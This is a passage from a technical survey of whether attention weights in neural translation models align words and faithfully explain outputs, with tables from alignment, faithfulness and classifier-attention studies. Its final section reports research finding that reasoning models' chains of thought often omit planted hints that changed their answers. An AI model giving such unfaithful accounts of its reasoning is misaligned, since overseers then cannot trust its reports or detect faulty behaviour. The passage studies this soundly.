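| Weights, important heads count more | 47.6% | 27.1% |
| Weights multiplied by vector length | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Weights, final tokens masked | 39.3% | 23.5% |
| Masking and important heads combined | 38.5% | 22.1% |
| fast_align | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| GIZA++ | 21.0% | 21.0% |

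Vector length lowered the error rate by 6.3 points under the usual reading and by 4.8 under the other. Masking did slightly better, which suggests that much of the benefit of vector length comes from discounting the final tokens, and also shows that the second-highest weight is often on the right word. But assigning the rows to the word just read changed the error rate by 16 to 21 points, more than any of these corrections did.

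Vector length can also help to choose a layer without gold alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues picked the layer whose vectors were longest on average. When they matched each row to the word the decoder had just read, that layer's alignment error rate (AER) was 25.0%, the same as the best layer's. When they matched each row to the word about to be produced, as is usual, the same rule gave an AER of 83.0%. They did not explain the difference. The likely reason is that vector length does not depend on which word a row is matched to, so the rule picks the same layer both times. That layer aligns the word just read, so its rows are off by one position under the usual matching.

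Choosing the single head with the longest vectors was riskier. That head had an alignment error rate between 23.6% and 25.7% in four of the five trained models, but 77.5% in the fifth.

The cancellation of weight and length also occurs outside translation. Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Earlier work had found very high attention weights on its separator token. The transformed vectors of that token were short, and they tended to be shorter where the weights were higher (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06.

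### Source and translation in one sequence

Large language models such as Llama and Gemma have no separate encoder and no cross-attention. To translate, they receive a single sequence containing an instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far, and extend it one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Their self-attention covers everything earlier in the sequence, so the weights for a target token add up to 1 across the instruction, the source and the preceding translation combined.

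A researcher can still obtain an attention matrix like those of older models by keeping only the columns for source tokens. Its rows no longer add up to 1, and a head may put almost none of its weight on source tokens. Each model also has many more matrices, from several hundred to more than a thousand, and most have nothing to do with alignment.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for the exceptions. They scored each head by comparing its strongest attention with known links between source and target tokens. If m target tokens have a linked source token, and head h puts its highest weight on the right one in gₕ cases, the head's translation score is

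$$\text{TS}_h=\frac{g_h}{m}.$$

This is close to the match score that Koehn and Knowles used in 2017, but it is computed for one head at a time and used to select heads rather than judge a model. Liu and colleagues found such heads in every model they studied. These heads were a small share of the total, and largely the same ones were active across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality and lowered performance on other multilingual tasks by varying amounts. Removing other heads at random had little effect on translation quality. During training, the number of such heads rose quickly, levelled off, and later declined.

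An online summary of the study, Papernotes' *Token Alignment Heads*, reports that the selection threshold was a translation score of 0.1 and that less than 8% of heads were selected. A head could therefore count as an alignment head by finding the right source token only slightly more than one time in ten. The summary also reports that when the researchers disabled 30 of these heads in a Llama model, the model copied out the English source rather than producing nonsense. This would suggest that the heads help find a word's counterpart in another language, not just read the source.

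The known links came from another language model because existing aligners cover few languages. That model's errors could affect which heads score well. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested this for related heads, which help a model find a passage in one language and report it in another. When GPT-4.1 supplied the links instead of a Qwen model, all 50 of the highest-scoring heads for English stayed the same, as did 48 of the 50 for Chinese. The choice of aligner evidently mattered little for these heads, although the two language models could share mistakes.

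### Heads that align and heads that translate

Other studies first measure how a head affects the translation and examine its attention afterwards, if at all. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identified the heads that causally affected translation, then classified them into three types by how much they attended to corresponding words. Heads of one type focus on source tokens.

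Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, used activation patching. They gave a model prompts containing five example translations and a sentence to translate, along with corrupted versions of these prompts. The translations in the corrupted examples were either in the wrong languages or in the right language but unrelated to their source sentences. The researchers then copied an attention head's average output from intact prompts into the model while it processed a corrupted one, and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered.

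Lasnier and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of attention heads had a marked effect on translation, about 5 out of 1,024 in one Gemma model. One group of heads controlled the choice of language and another preserved meaning, with little overlap. The same heads were important in all 20 translation directions. When the researchers disabled 1% of the heads, translation became substantially worse.

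The heads that Lasnier and colleagues found by activation patching did not include the alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had found in a small Qwen model. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. Activation patching detects heads whose output differs between the intact and the corrupted prompt. Both prompts end with the same source sentence, so a head that matched words the same way in both would score close to zero, even if the translation depended heavily on it.

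A further experiment supports the distinction. Lasnier and colleagues averaged the outputs of their selected heads over many sentences and added these averages to a model given a sentence but no instruction. Adding them for about 1% of the heads of each type made the model translate about as well as an explicit instruction did. Because an average over many sentences cannot contain the word correspondences of a new one, these heads must specify the task, while other parts of the model find the relevant source words.

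*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), which compared 56 translation directions in two models, also found that largely the same heads were important for translation across language pairs, with Hebrew and Hindi differing most from the rest. The most important heads were concentrated in layers 15 to 20. Disabling the ten heads with the largest positive effect on translation also weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. A head can thus contribute to translation without being specific to it, and without its attention resembling a word alignment.

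### Alignment heads in live translation

A live translation system has to decide how much to write before the speaker has finished. AlignAtt, which Papi, Turchi and Negri introduced in 2023, makes this decision with attention weights, originally those from cross-attention. Before the system commits to a target word, it checks which part of the source has the highest weight. If that part has not yet arrived in reliable form, the system waits.

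*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) adapts the AlignAtt method to a language model. A speech recogniser turns English speech into text, and Google's Gemma-4 E4B translates the text into German, Italian or Chinese. Each time new speech arrives, Gemma drafts up to 16 further tokens. The program reads the draft from left to right and stops at the first token whose strongest source attention lies beyond the part of the transcript it may use, allowing a margin of one token. It keeps only the complete words before that point.

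To select heads, Fuxa and Macháček had GPT-5 mini align the words of existing translations and then calculated the translation score of all 336 heads in Gemma. They kept the best eight for each language pair, or 2.4%. The selected heads lay mostly in a limited region of the later layers. Combined, the eight heads found the right source token far more often than all 336 heads did:

| Direction | Score, best 8 heads | Score, all 336 heads |
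|---|---|---|
| English–German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| English–Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| English–Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

Despite this accuracy, the heads placed most of their attention outside the source. For drafted words in 78 test texts, an average of 81% of attention fell on the instruction, the earlier translation and other parts of the prompt, 9% on source tokens that the program could use, 8% on source tokens it could not use yet, and 2% on the draft itself. For the words that the program accepted, the share on source tokens it could not use yet was only 1%.

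The scores can be high even though the source gets a low share of attention, because the program compares source tokens only with each other. A source token can have the highest weight in the source with just a few per cent of the total. The design includes optional checks that would reject a word with too little attention on the source, but Fuxa and Macháček left them off. Some of the attention outside the source may go to positions that contribute almost nothing, like the end-of-sentence mark in older Transformers, though they did not measure this.

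The table compares the system with the organisers' baseline for IWSLT 2026, an annual speech translation competition. The test material was 21 academic talks. Delay is the average lag behind the speaker, excluding computing time.

| Direction | Setting | Baseline BLEU | Baseline delay | AlignAtt4LLM BLEU | AlignAtt4LLM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | fast | 22.4 | 1.81 s | 28.8 | 2.00 s |
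| | slow | 26.3 | 2.63 s | 32.6 | 3.53 s |
| English–Italian | fast | 30.6 | 1.76 s | 40.1 | 1.98 s |
| | slow | 37.3 | 3.30 s | 44.5 | 3.48 s |
| English–Chinese | fast | 40.9 | 1.91 s | 36.0 | 1.95 s |
| | slow | 43.9 | 3.48 s | 39.9 | 3.27 s |

For German, the fast setting scored higher than the slow baseline, with less delay. For Chinese, the system did worse than the baseline, even though its attention heads aligned Chinese best. Fuxa and Macháček attribute this partly to Gemma's weaker Chinese. Waiting for the whole recording before translating would have given 38.6 BLEU for German, 49.9 for Italian and 48.5 for Chinese. Live translation scored between 5 and 10 points lower at the settings they tested for German and Italian.

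A separate English–German test isolates the value of choosing good heads, which these comparisons do not do because the systems differ in other ways. With the best eight heads, the system scored 0.879 on XCOMET, a trained quality measure on which 1 is best, with a delay of 1.96 seconds. With all 336 heads, it scored 0.885 with a delay of 2.06 seconds. The best eight heads had a 22-point advantage in alignment accuracy, but this produced no gain in translation quality and saved only a tenth of a second. The main practical benefit of using fewer heads was less computation.

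Papi and Bentivogli (2026), in *DOA*, reached a similar result with language models that take speech directly as input. They kept the attention from target tokens to the audio and linked each token to the moment with the highest weight. Averaging all layers and heads worked about as well as any choice they tried. No single layer improved both quality and delay, and six layers failed completely. Some heads were slightly better than the average.

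Averaging does much more harm when researchers measure alignment itself, as in the tests on older Transformers, probably because that task requires more precision. When links are scored against a gold alignment, a link to the neighbouring word counts as an error. A live translation system only has to detect whether the relevant part of the source has arrived, and a link that is a word or two out usually leads to the same decision.

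## Whether attention explains the translation it helps produce

Phrase-based statistical translation programs built their output from stored translations of source phrases. The word alignment recorded which source phrase each target phrase came from, so, as Stahlberg points out, it explained why the target phrase was there. A neural decoder keeps no such record, so how well its attention weights match a bilingual reader's links doesn't show how much they affect the output.

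### One case of each

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar give an example of aligned weights that make no difference to the word produced. Their model translated a German sentence about making some material "für alle verfügbar" (accessible to everyone). When it wrote "accessible", most of the attention was on "verfügbar", the word an annotator would also align with it. The researchers then took all the weight off "verfügbar" and gave the most to "alle" (everyone), and the model still wrote "accessible".

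The original heatmap suggests that the model wrote "accessible" because it attended to "verfügbar". The experiment shows that the model did not need to attend to that position, but the word itself may still have influenced the translation. "Alle" stands next to "verfügbar", and the encoder read the sentence in both directions, so the state at "alle" probably contained information about "verfügbar".

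Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the opposite case. When their Transformer predicted "for" after "thanking", for example, it attended to the final source tokens. No annotator would align "for" with those tokens, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the weight affects the prediction by keeping source information out. Their evidence is less direct because they did not change the weights and check the output.

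### Replacing the weights

The "accessible" example comes from a test of all 139,465 tokens in the translations produced by the researchers' recurrent German–English model. At each step, they replaced the model's attention weights and checked whether the same word still had the highest probability. They kept the preceding translation fixed, so a change at one word could not affect the next.

They replaced the weights in three ways. In the running example, the weights for "read" are 0.10 on "ich", 0.45 on "habe", 0.05 on "das", 0.10 on "Buch" and 0.30 on "gelesen". Uniform weights would give every word 0.20. Shuffling would reassign the same five weights so that "habe" no longer had the highest. The third replacement removes the highest weight and rescales the others, so "habe" would get 0 and "gelesen" would rise to 0.55.

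The table also includes three replacements that the researchers used to learn more about the decoder, not to contradict the original weights.

| Replacement | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform weights | 53% | 11% |
| Highest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Unchanged under at least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All weight on the last encoder state | 20% | 2% |
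| All weight on the position with the highest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Highest weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |

Function words made up 68% of the output, so about 53% of all words stayed the same under at least one contradictory set of weights. The content words that stayed the same most often included "bit" (88% of its occurrences) and "course" (87%), which are easy to guess after "a little" and "of". The end-of-sentence mark stayed the same in 94% of cases, so an engineer investigating why a translation stops too early would learn little from the attention weights at that step.

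According to the paper, if contradictory weights produce the same word, the original weights cannot justify it. This standard is demanding because the source and the preceding translation may each be enough to produce a word. Changing the information from one of them would then have no visible effect, even though both contributed. The test also records only whether the most probable word stays the same. A fall in that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 would count as no change if no other word overtook it.

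Removing the highest weight can even improve the alignment. In the running example, it moves most of the attention from the auxiliary "habe" to the correct verb, "gelesen". If the model still wrote "read", that would hardly show that attention was irrelevant. But the researchers tried only three replacements, and a wider search would probably have found more words that stay the same under contradictory weights.

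The last two rows bear on Ghader and Monz's claim that verbs need attention on source words other than the aligned one. Moving all the weight to the strongest position left 83% of content words unchanged, so the rest of the attention usually wasn't needed to produce them. The rest of the attention mattered more for function words. Spreading it evenly instead of removing it raised the unchanged share from 71% to 86% for function words, but only from 83% to 86% for content words. This is only indirect evidence about verbs, because the study doesn't report them separately and the strongest position is not always the aligned one.

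### Training a model to depend on its attention

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned the three replacements into a score:

$$F=\frac{\text{words that change under all three replacements}}{\text{all words}}.$$

They then trained models to score higher. Starting from an ordinary trained model, they added a term to the loss for the probability of the model's original word ŷᵢ under altered weights α′:

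$$L=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x,\alpha)+\sum_i\log p(\hat y_i\mid y_{<i},x,\alpha').$$

Training lowers the second term by making the original word less probable when the weights are wrong. The researchers capped this term so that pushing an already small probability closer to zero would not lower it further. The table shows the share of words that changed in their German–English model.

| Replacement | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
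|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weight removed | 81% | 91% | 45% | 87% |
| Uniform weights | 90% | 98% | 48% | 100% |
| Shuffled weights | 93% | 98% | 64% | 99% |
| All three | 76% | 89% | 32% | 86% |

BLEU rose slightly, from 24.85 to 25.21. On Czech–English, it rose from 19.68 to 20.40, and the score for function words rose from 33% to 82%. In one German example, "es ist alles hier" ("it's all here"), the ordinary model wrote "it's all right" with both its original and altered attention. The retrained model wrote "it's all here". The ordinary model had apparently continued a familiar English phrase, and the new training made it rely more on the source.

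The training rewarded the same behaviour that the score measures, so some improvement was expected. Models trained on only one replacement provide better evidence. After training with shuffled weights on Czech–English, 97% of function words changed under uniform weights, up from 48%. The decoder had become more dependent on its attention in general, not just sensitive to one kind of shuffling.

A high score shows that the output depends on the attention weights, but not that the strongest weight identifies the reason for a word. A decoder that failed whenever it received unfamiliar weights would score 100%, even if every weight in its heatmap were one position off. An explanation also requires knowing what information the decoder gets from each position.

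The experiment also shows that sharper heatmaps are not necessarily more faithful. Moradi and colleagues trained another model to concentrate its attention, which cut the average entropy on German–English from 0.89 to 0.43. Its faithfulness score stayed at 76% for content words and rose by one point, to 33%, for function words. The model trained for faithfulness had higher entropy than the original, at 1.00. This is a problem for *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, which describes the attention of larger models as more interpretable because it is more focused and agrees better with statistical alignments. More focused attention may make a heatmap easier to read, but in these experiments it did not make the output depend more on the weights.

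Training can also make attention less informative. As Moradi and colleagues note, Pruthi and colleagues found in 2020 that models can learn to show altered attention with little loss of quality.

### Gradients as an estimate of influence

A different kind of test asks how much each source word influences the prediction and compares the answer with the attention weights. One can remove each source word in turn, as the prediction-difference method does, or estimate the effect of removal from gradients, which measure how steeply the probability rises or falls with small changes to the input. If vⱼ is the embedding of source word j, with components vⱼ₁, vⱼ₂ and so on, the score that Ding and colleagues use is

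$$\psi_{ij}=\sum_d v_{jd}\,\frac{\partial p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{\partial v_{jd}}.$$

Suppose an embedding has two components, 0.5 and −0.2, and the probability of the target word rises at rates of 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, as they increase. The score is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20. If these rates stayed constant as the components went to zero, replacing the embedding with zeros would lower the probability by 0.20.

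The slopes of a neural network vary with the input. For example, when the model gives an output word a probability close to 1, the slopes can be close to zero even for a source word that the prediction depends on. Ding and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over noisy copies of the input. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER) in per cent for German into English. It includes a convolutional model, which processes a sentence through overlapping windows of words.

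| Method | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention, averaged over noisy copies | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient score, single input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient score, averaged over noisy copies | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

The averaged gradient score aligned words better than attention in all three models, by 11 to 17 points. Averaging the attention weights the same way made their alignments worse, so the noise alone does not explain the improvement. For the convolutional model, the gradient score slightly beat fast_align, which had an AER of 28.4%.

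Ding and colleagues concluded that translation models learn interpretable alignments that the right method can reveal. Their results support this because the method does not change the trained model. The results are weaker evidence that gradients explain predictions better than attention does, because the study scored both methods against human word alignments and did not test how changing the input affected the predictions.

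### Whether better alignment means a better explanation

It is reasonable to treat alignment as evidence of faithfulness, because a model that correctly translates "Buch" as "book" almost certainly got that information from "Buch". A method that regularly attributed correct translations to unrelated source words would need special justification. This argument is strongest for content words, whose translations the decoder can seldom guess from the preceding text.

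The results for different kinds of words fit this argument. The table compares the attention that Ghader and Monz measured on linked words with the faithfulness scores that Moradi and colleagues measured before their special training, both for German–English.

| Target word | Attention on linked source words | Words that change when the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% | 84% |
| Nouns | 68% | 63% |
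| Adjectives | 66% | 68% |
| Punctuation | 55% | 19% |
| Adverbs | 50% | 66% |
| Verbs | 49% | 47% |
| Adpositions | 47% | 30% |
| Determiners | 45% | 35% |
| Pronouns | 45% | 42% |
| Particles | 36% | 13% |

Apart from punctuation, words with better-aligned attention also tend to depend more on that attention. The figures come from different models, and those in the last column look low beside the overall 76% for content words, so the order is more informative than the exact values. The pattern probably arises because numerals and nouns depend heavily on particular source words, which would keep their attention aligned and make them sensitive to changes in it. But the table does not show that a better-aligned heatmap for the same word would be more faithful.

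Comparisons between methods support the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the words a method marks as important are enough to predict the model's output. For each prediction, they took the highest-ranked source words and an equal number of the highest-ranked preceding target words. They trained separate networks to predict the model's choice from those words alone. They measured the networks' perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 5.5 means the network was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely words.

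| Method | AER | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 42.8% | 5.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 51.1% | 10.7 |
| Attention | 53.4% | 13.8 |
| Gradient score, single input | 77.7% | 119.5 |

The AER figures are for German–English. The first comes from the study that introduced prediction difference and the others from Ding and colleagues. The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, although the models differ. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the gradient score averaged over noisy copies aligned words best. Li and colleagues did not test that version, so their perplexity of 119.5 does not apply to it.

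Attention is also at a disadvantage in this test. The other three methods start from the word the model chose, so their selection of important words can itself reveal something about that word. Attention weights cannot do this because they do not depend on the choice, which may explain some of the gap between 13.8 and 5.5. When Li and colleagues used the original Transformer with all other words masked, instead of training a new network, attention and gradient size performed almost equally (196.9 and 193.4). Prediction difference was still well ahead at 54.3.

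Alignment can improve without any gain in faithfulness. The clearest case is Shift-Att, which reads attention one step late. It aligns words well, but the weights it uses come too late to influence the word being aligned. Ferrando and Costa-jussà decided against late reading in their analysis of explanations for a similar reason, even though it gave much better alignments. In another example, Garg and colleagues supervised a single attention head, which greatly improved alignment while translation quality stayed about the same.

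Matching word alignments and explaining predictions also require different treatment of negative influence. In a sentence from Ding and colleagues, the German word "nur" (only) made "should" much less likely. People would not link the two words, so the gradient score rightly gives the pair a negative value. An unsigned score, which measures only the size of the gradient, marks "nur" as important for "should". With averaging, the unsigned score had an AER of 40.7% on the convolutional model, compared with 27.3% for the signed score. But "nur" did influence the prediction, and someone investigating why the model avoided a word would want to know that. Ding and colleagues consider the unsigned score adequate for error analysis.

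A related problem arises when a model mistranslates a word because it relied on the wrong part of the source. A faithful explanation should point to that part, but AER would penalise it for doing so. Moradi and colleagues reject AER as a measure of faithfulness because an explanation should be just as accurate for wrong decisions as for right ones. Li and colleagues add that AER cannot assess explanations for target words with no alignment link. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to compare explanation methods because alignment is ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

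Better alignment is therefore direct evidence that an explanation is more plausible. It is also some evidence of faithfulness for correctly translated content words, provided that the weights could have affected the word and were not trained to match alignments. It is poor evidence of faithfulness for function words and translation errors.

### Whether misaligned attention still explains predictions

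Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention weights fail to align words but largely explain the model's predictions. They argue that strong attention to the final source tokens is wrong as an alignment but correctly shows that the source had little influence on the prediction. This holds only if such a token contributes almost nothing to the decoder and the model predicts the words that attend to it mainly from the preceding translation.

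The near-zero contribution is the best supported part of the argument, since all five of their trained models had such a token. They also found that the encoder states of the final tokens differed sharply from all the others, but they only conjecture that these states contain little information about the sentence.

Their evidence that the model predicts these words mainly from the preceding translation comes from their noise test, which measures the influence of the source by the variance of the target word's probability over N noisy versions of the source embeddings:

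$$C_S(y_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(P_n-\bar P)^2.$$

Here Pₙ is the word's probability with the nth noisy source, and P̄ is the average of these probabilities. In their example sentence, the cross-attention output for words such as "gentlemen" was small, as the argument predicts. The noise was only 1% of each embedding's length, so the method measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a word. Most of this evidence comes from one sentence. For the full test set, they report attention by part of speech, and those results only partly fit the argument.

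Controlling the influence of the source also does not explain about two fifths of the errors in the best layer, because in those the strongest attention fell on an ordinary source word.

The most useful missing test would be to move the attention for "for" from the end-of-sentence mark to an ordinary source word, so that more source information reached the decoder. If the model then wrote a different word, the original weight would have had the effect that Ferrando and Costa-jussà propose. If it still wrote "for", the preceding "thanking" would have been enough to produce the word regardless of the attention. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* gives a reason to expect no change in many cases, because its recurrent model still produced "of" under at least one replacement of the attention weights in 87% of the word's occurrences. Transformers may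 behave differently, because they have many heads and layers.

The phrase "largely explain" therefore overstates the evidence, although Ferrando and Costa-jussà give a convincing account of what one common misalignment does inside the attention layer.

### Speech models and student models

The most detailed comparison of cross-attention with measured influence is the speech study by Papi and colleagues, who blanked out parts of the audio thousands of times. Across their models, languages and tasks, the correlation between attention and the influence of the audio was between 0.49 and 0.63. The share of variation that one quantity accounts for in another is the square of their correlation, so attention accounted for between 24% and 40% of the variation in influence. Papi and colleagues say that attention accounts for about half of the relevance of the input, hence "half explanation" in their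 title, but this treats the correlation itself as the share.

The correlation also depends on how one summarises the influence scores. The blanking method gives a score for each sound frequency at each moment, while attention covers only time. In the last layer of the English speech recognition model, the correlation on development data was 0.58 using the highest score at each moment and 0.47 using the average.

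Papi and colleagues also ran a deletion test on this model. They blanked out the audio in steps of 5%, starting with the moments a method rated most important, and measured how much the transcription deteriorated. A higher score means the method was better at identifying important moments. Attention scored 41.2, and the influence scores summarised by moment scored 52.9. The full influence scores reached 91.3, but they can single out particular frequencies, so 52.9 is the fairer comparison. Attention did worse, but without a score for deleting random moments, it is hard to say how well attention identifies important moments.

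Measured influence agreed better with averaged attention than with single heads, whereas in text alignment a few good heads beat the average. No single head in the English model had a correlation above 0.52, while the average of the last layer's heads reached 0.59. Attention weights are also much faster to obtain. Measuring influence took about 27 hours for the smallest model, while transcribing the test set, which also produces the attention weights, took about two and a half minutes.

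In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) applied eight explanation methods, including attention and several kinds of gradient, to trained translation models. They then gave the resulting importance scores to a new "student" model and measured how much its translations improved. They assumed that a better explanation should help the student more.

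When the scores came from Marian-MT, a Transformer trained for one language pair, attention was among the three most useful methods. The best methods raised the student's BLEU score by up to 20.0 points on German–English and 28.8 on French–English. With mBART, a larger multilingual model, attention did less well relative to other methods. On French–English it raised BLEU by 32.6 points, compared with 35.9 for a method that measures the effect of setting value vectors to zero. On German–English, three of the four ways of combining mBART's attention scores with the student's own attention made the student worse.

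Gains this large would be extraordinary for a standard translation system. Nourbakhsh and colleagues explain that they calculated the scores using the finished translation, which the student had to reproduce, and supplied them during testing as well as training. The scores could therefore contain clues to the answer, such as the translation's length and word order, so the researchers present the results as relative measures of explanation quality. Even the ranking is hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness, because a method whose scores revealed more of the translation would help the student more, whether or not the original model had relied on the source words the method highlighted.

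## The same question in text classifiers and in models' written reasoning

The best-known dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions concerned text classifiers, which assign documents to categories. In 2019, two groups altered classifiers' attention weights and found that the predictions often stayed the same. A third group disputed what this proved. A similar question later arose about the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

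### Attention weights in classifiers

In these classifiers, an encoder turns the words of a document into vectors, attention combines them into one vector, and a final layer predicts the category. A heatmap of the attention weights over a film review seems to show which words led the model to classify it as negative.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on seven classification data sets, including film reviews, news and hospital records. They also tested it on question answering and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

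For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by the effect of removing the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data set and category. With an encoder that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from the encoder mixing information between positions, as it does in translation models.

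In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights. In one negative review, the model put the most attention on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found other weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same probability. They searched systematically for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found almost completely different weights. Hospital records that the model labelled as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words are enough to settle the diagnosis.

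The formula for a two-category classifier shows why alternatives are easy to find. With σ as the function that turns a score into a probability and θ as the final layer's trained numbers, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_j\alpha_jh_j\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j\alpha_jz_j\Big),\qquad z_j=\theta\cdot h_j.$$

Each position contributes a single number, zⱼ. If the encoder has spread the negative sentiment across words so that "waste" and "was" both have a value of −4.6, putting all the weight on either gives a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. For a review of 179 words, the average length in one data set, countless sets of weights give the same weighted average and therefore the same prediction.

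In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the encoder states by importance, whatever words those states represent. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten categories. In models that attended to sentences, they set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked the predicted category, then repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight instead. For 84% to 90% of documents, neither change altered the category. Documents often repeat the evidence for their category, which may explain part of this result.

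They then removed weights one after another until the category changed. This often took fewer removals in order of gradient than in order of attention, highest first. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread information across positions, and cited the one-position shift that Koehn and Knowles had found in translation.

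### Whether alternative weights settle the matter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, a second account does not refute the first. They accepted that very different alternatives matter to anyone looking for a single faithful account.

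Their main technical objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text. A trained model computes its weights with one mechanism for all texts, and that mechanism might never produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. Its loss for each text was

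$$L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

The first term measures the difference between the predictions of the adversary a and the original b, and the second rewards a difference between their attention weights. On film reviews, one such adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. For most data sets, however, the weights could not differ as much as the separately chosen ones without changing the predictions more.

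Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights helped a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, with the simpler model's results in the last three columns. The adversaries here had strongly altered weights.

| Data set | Original model | Original design, uniform weights | Simple, uniform weights | Simple, original's weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
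|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple model on every data set, while the adversary's weights helped on only two and made it worse on the others. So trained attention contains useful information about the words. The result is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the original model computed its weights after reading the whole text, and they could carry clues to the text's category.

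The two sides were partly testing different claims. To test whether a prediction depended on particular weights, researchers only need to replace those weights for that one text, as Moradi and colleagues did for translation. To show that training could just as well have produced a different heatmap, they need to train an adversarial model. Jain and Wallace's experiment supports the first kind of conclusion, but Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that it does not establish the second.

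### Why translation models differ

Another problem is that some classifiers hardly need attention, as the "uniform weights" column of the table shows. On two news data sets, fixing the weights at equal values lowered F1 by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both data sets from their later tests. Jain and Wallace did not test translation.

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared the tasks directly. They trained some models with uniform attention weights throughout, and shuffled the attention weights of others after normal training. The table shows the change in BLEU for translation and in accuracy, in percentage points, for the other tasks.

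| Task | Score with attention | Uniform weights throughout | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.7% | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| News topics | 96.4% | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Inference | 75.7% | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| English–German, image captions | 31.3 BLEU | −10.4 | −29.7 |
| English–German, news commentary | 12.6 BLEU | −8.7 | −12.1 |

A text classifier makes one prediction from one weighted average of the encoder states, and an unweighted average may contain all the information it needs. A translation decoder needs different source information at each step. With uniform attention weights, it receives the same average at every step, much like the single source vector used in translation models before attention.

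Vashishth and colleagues also point out that a classifier's attention scores depend only on the document and act as a gate that makes some positions count for more. In translation, the scores depend on the decoder's state as well.

The 2019 results for classifiers therefore do not carry over directly to translation. Translation models need attention in general, but not every row of a heatmap explains the model's output, since models still produced some function words when given contradictory attention weights.

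### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is much easier to read than a heatmap, and developers hope to use it to detect faulty or deceptive behaviour.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

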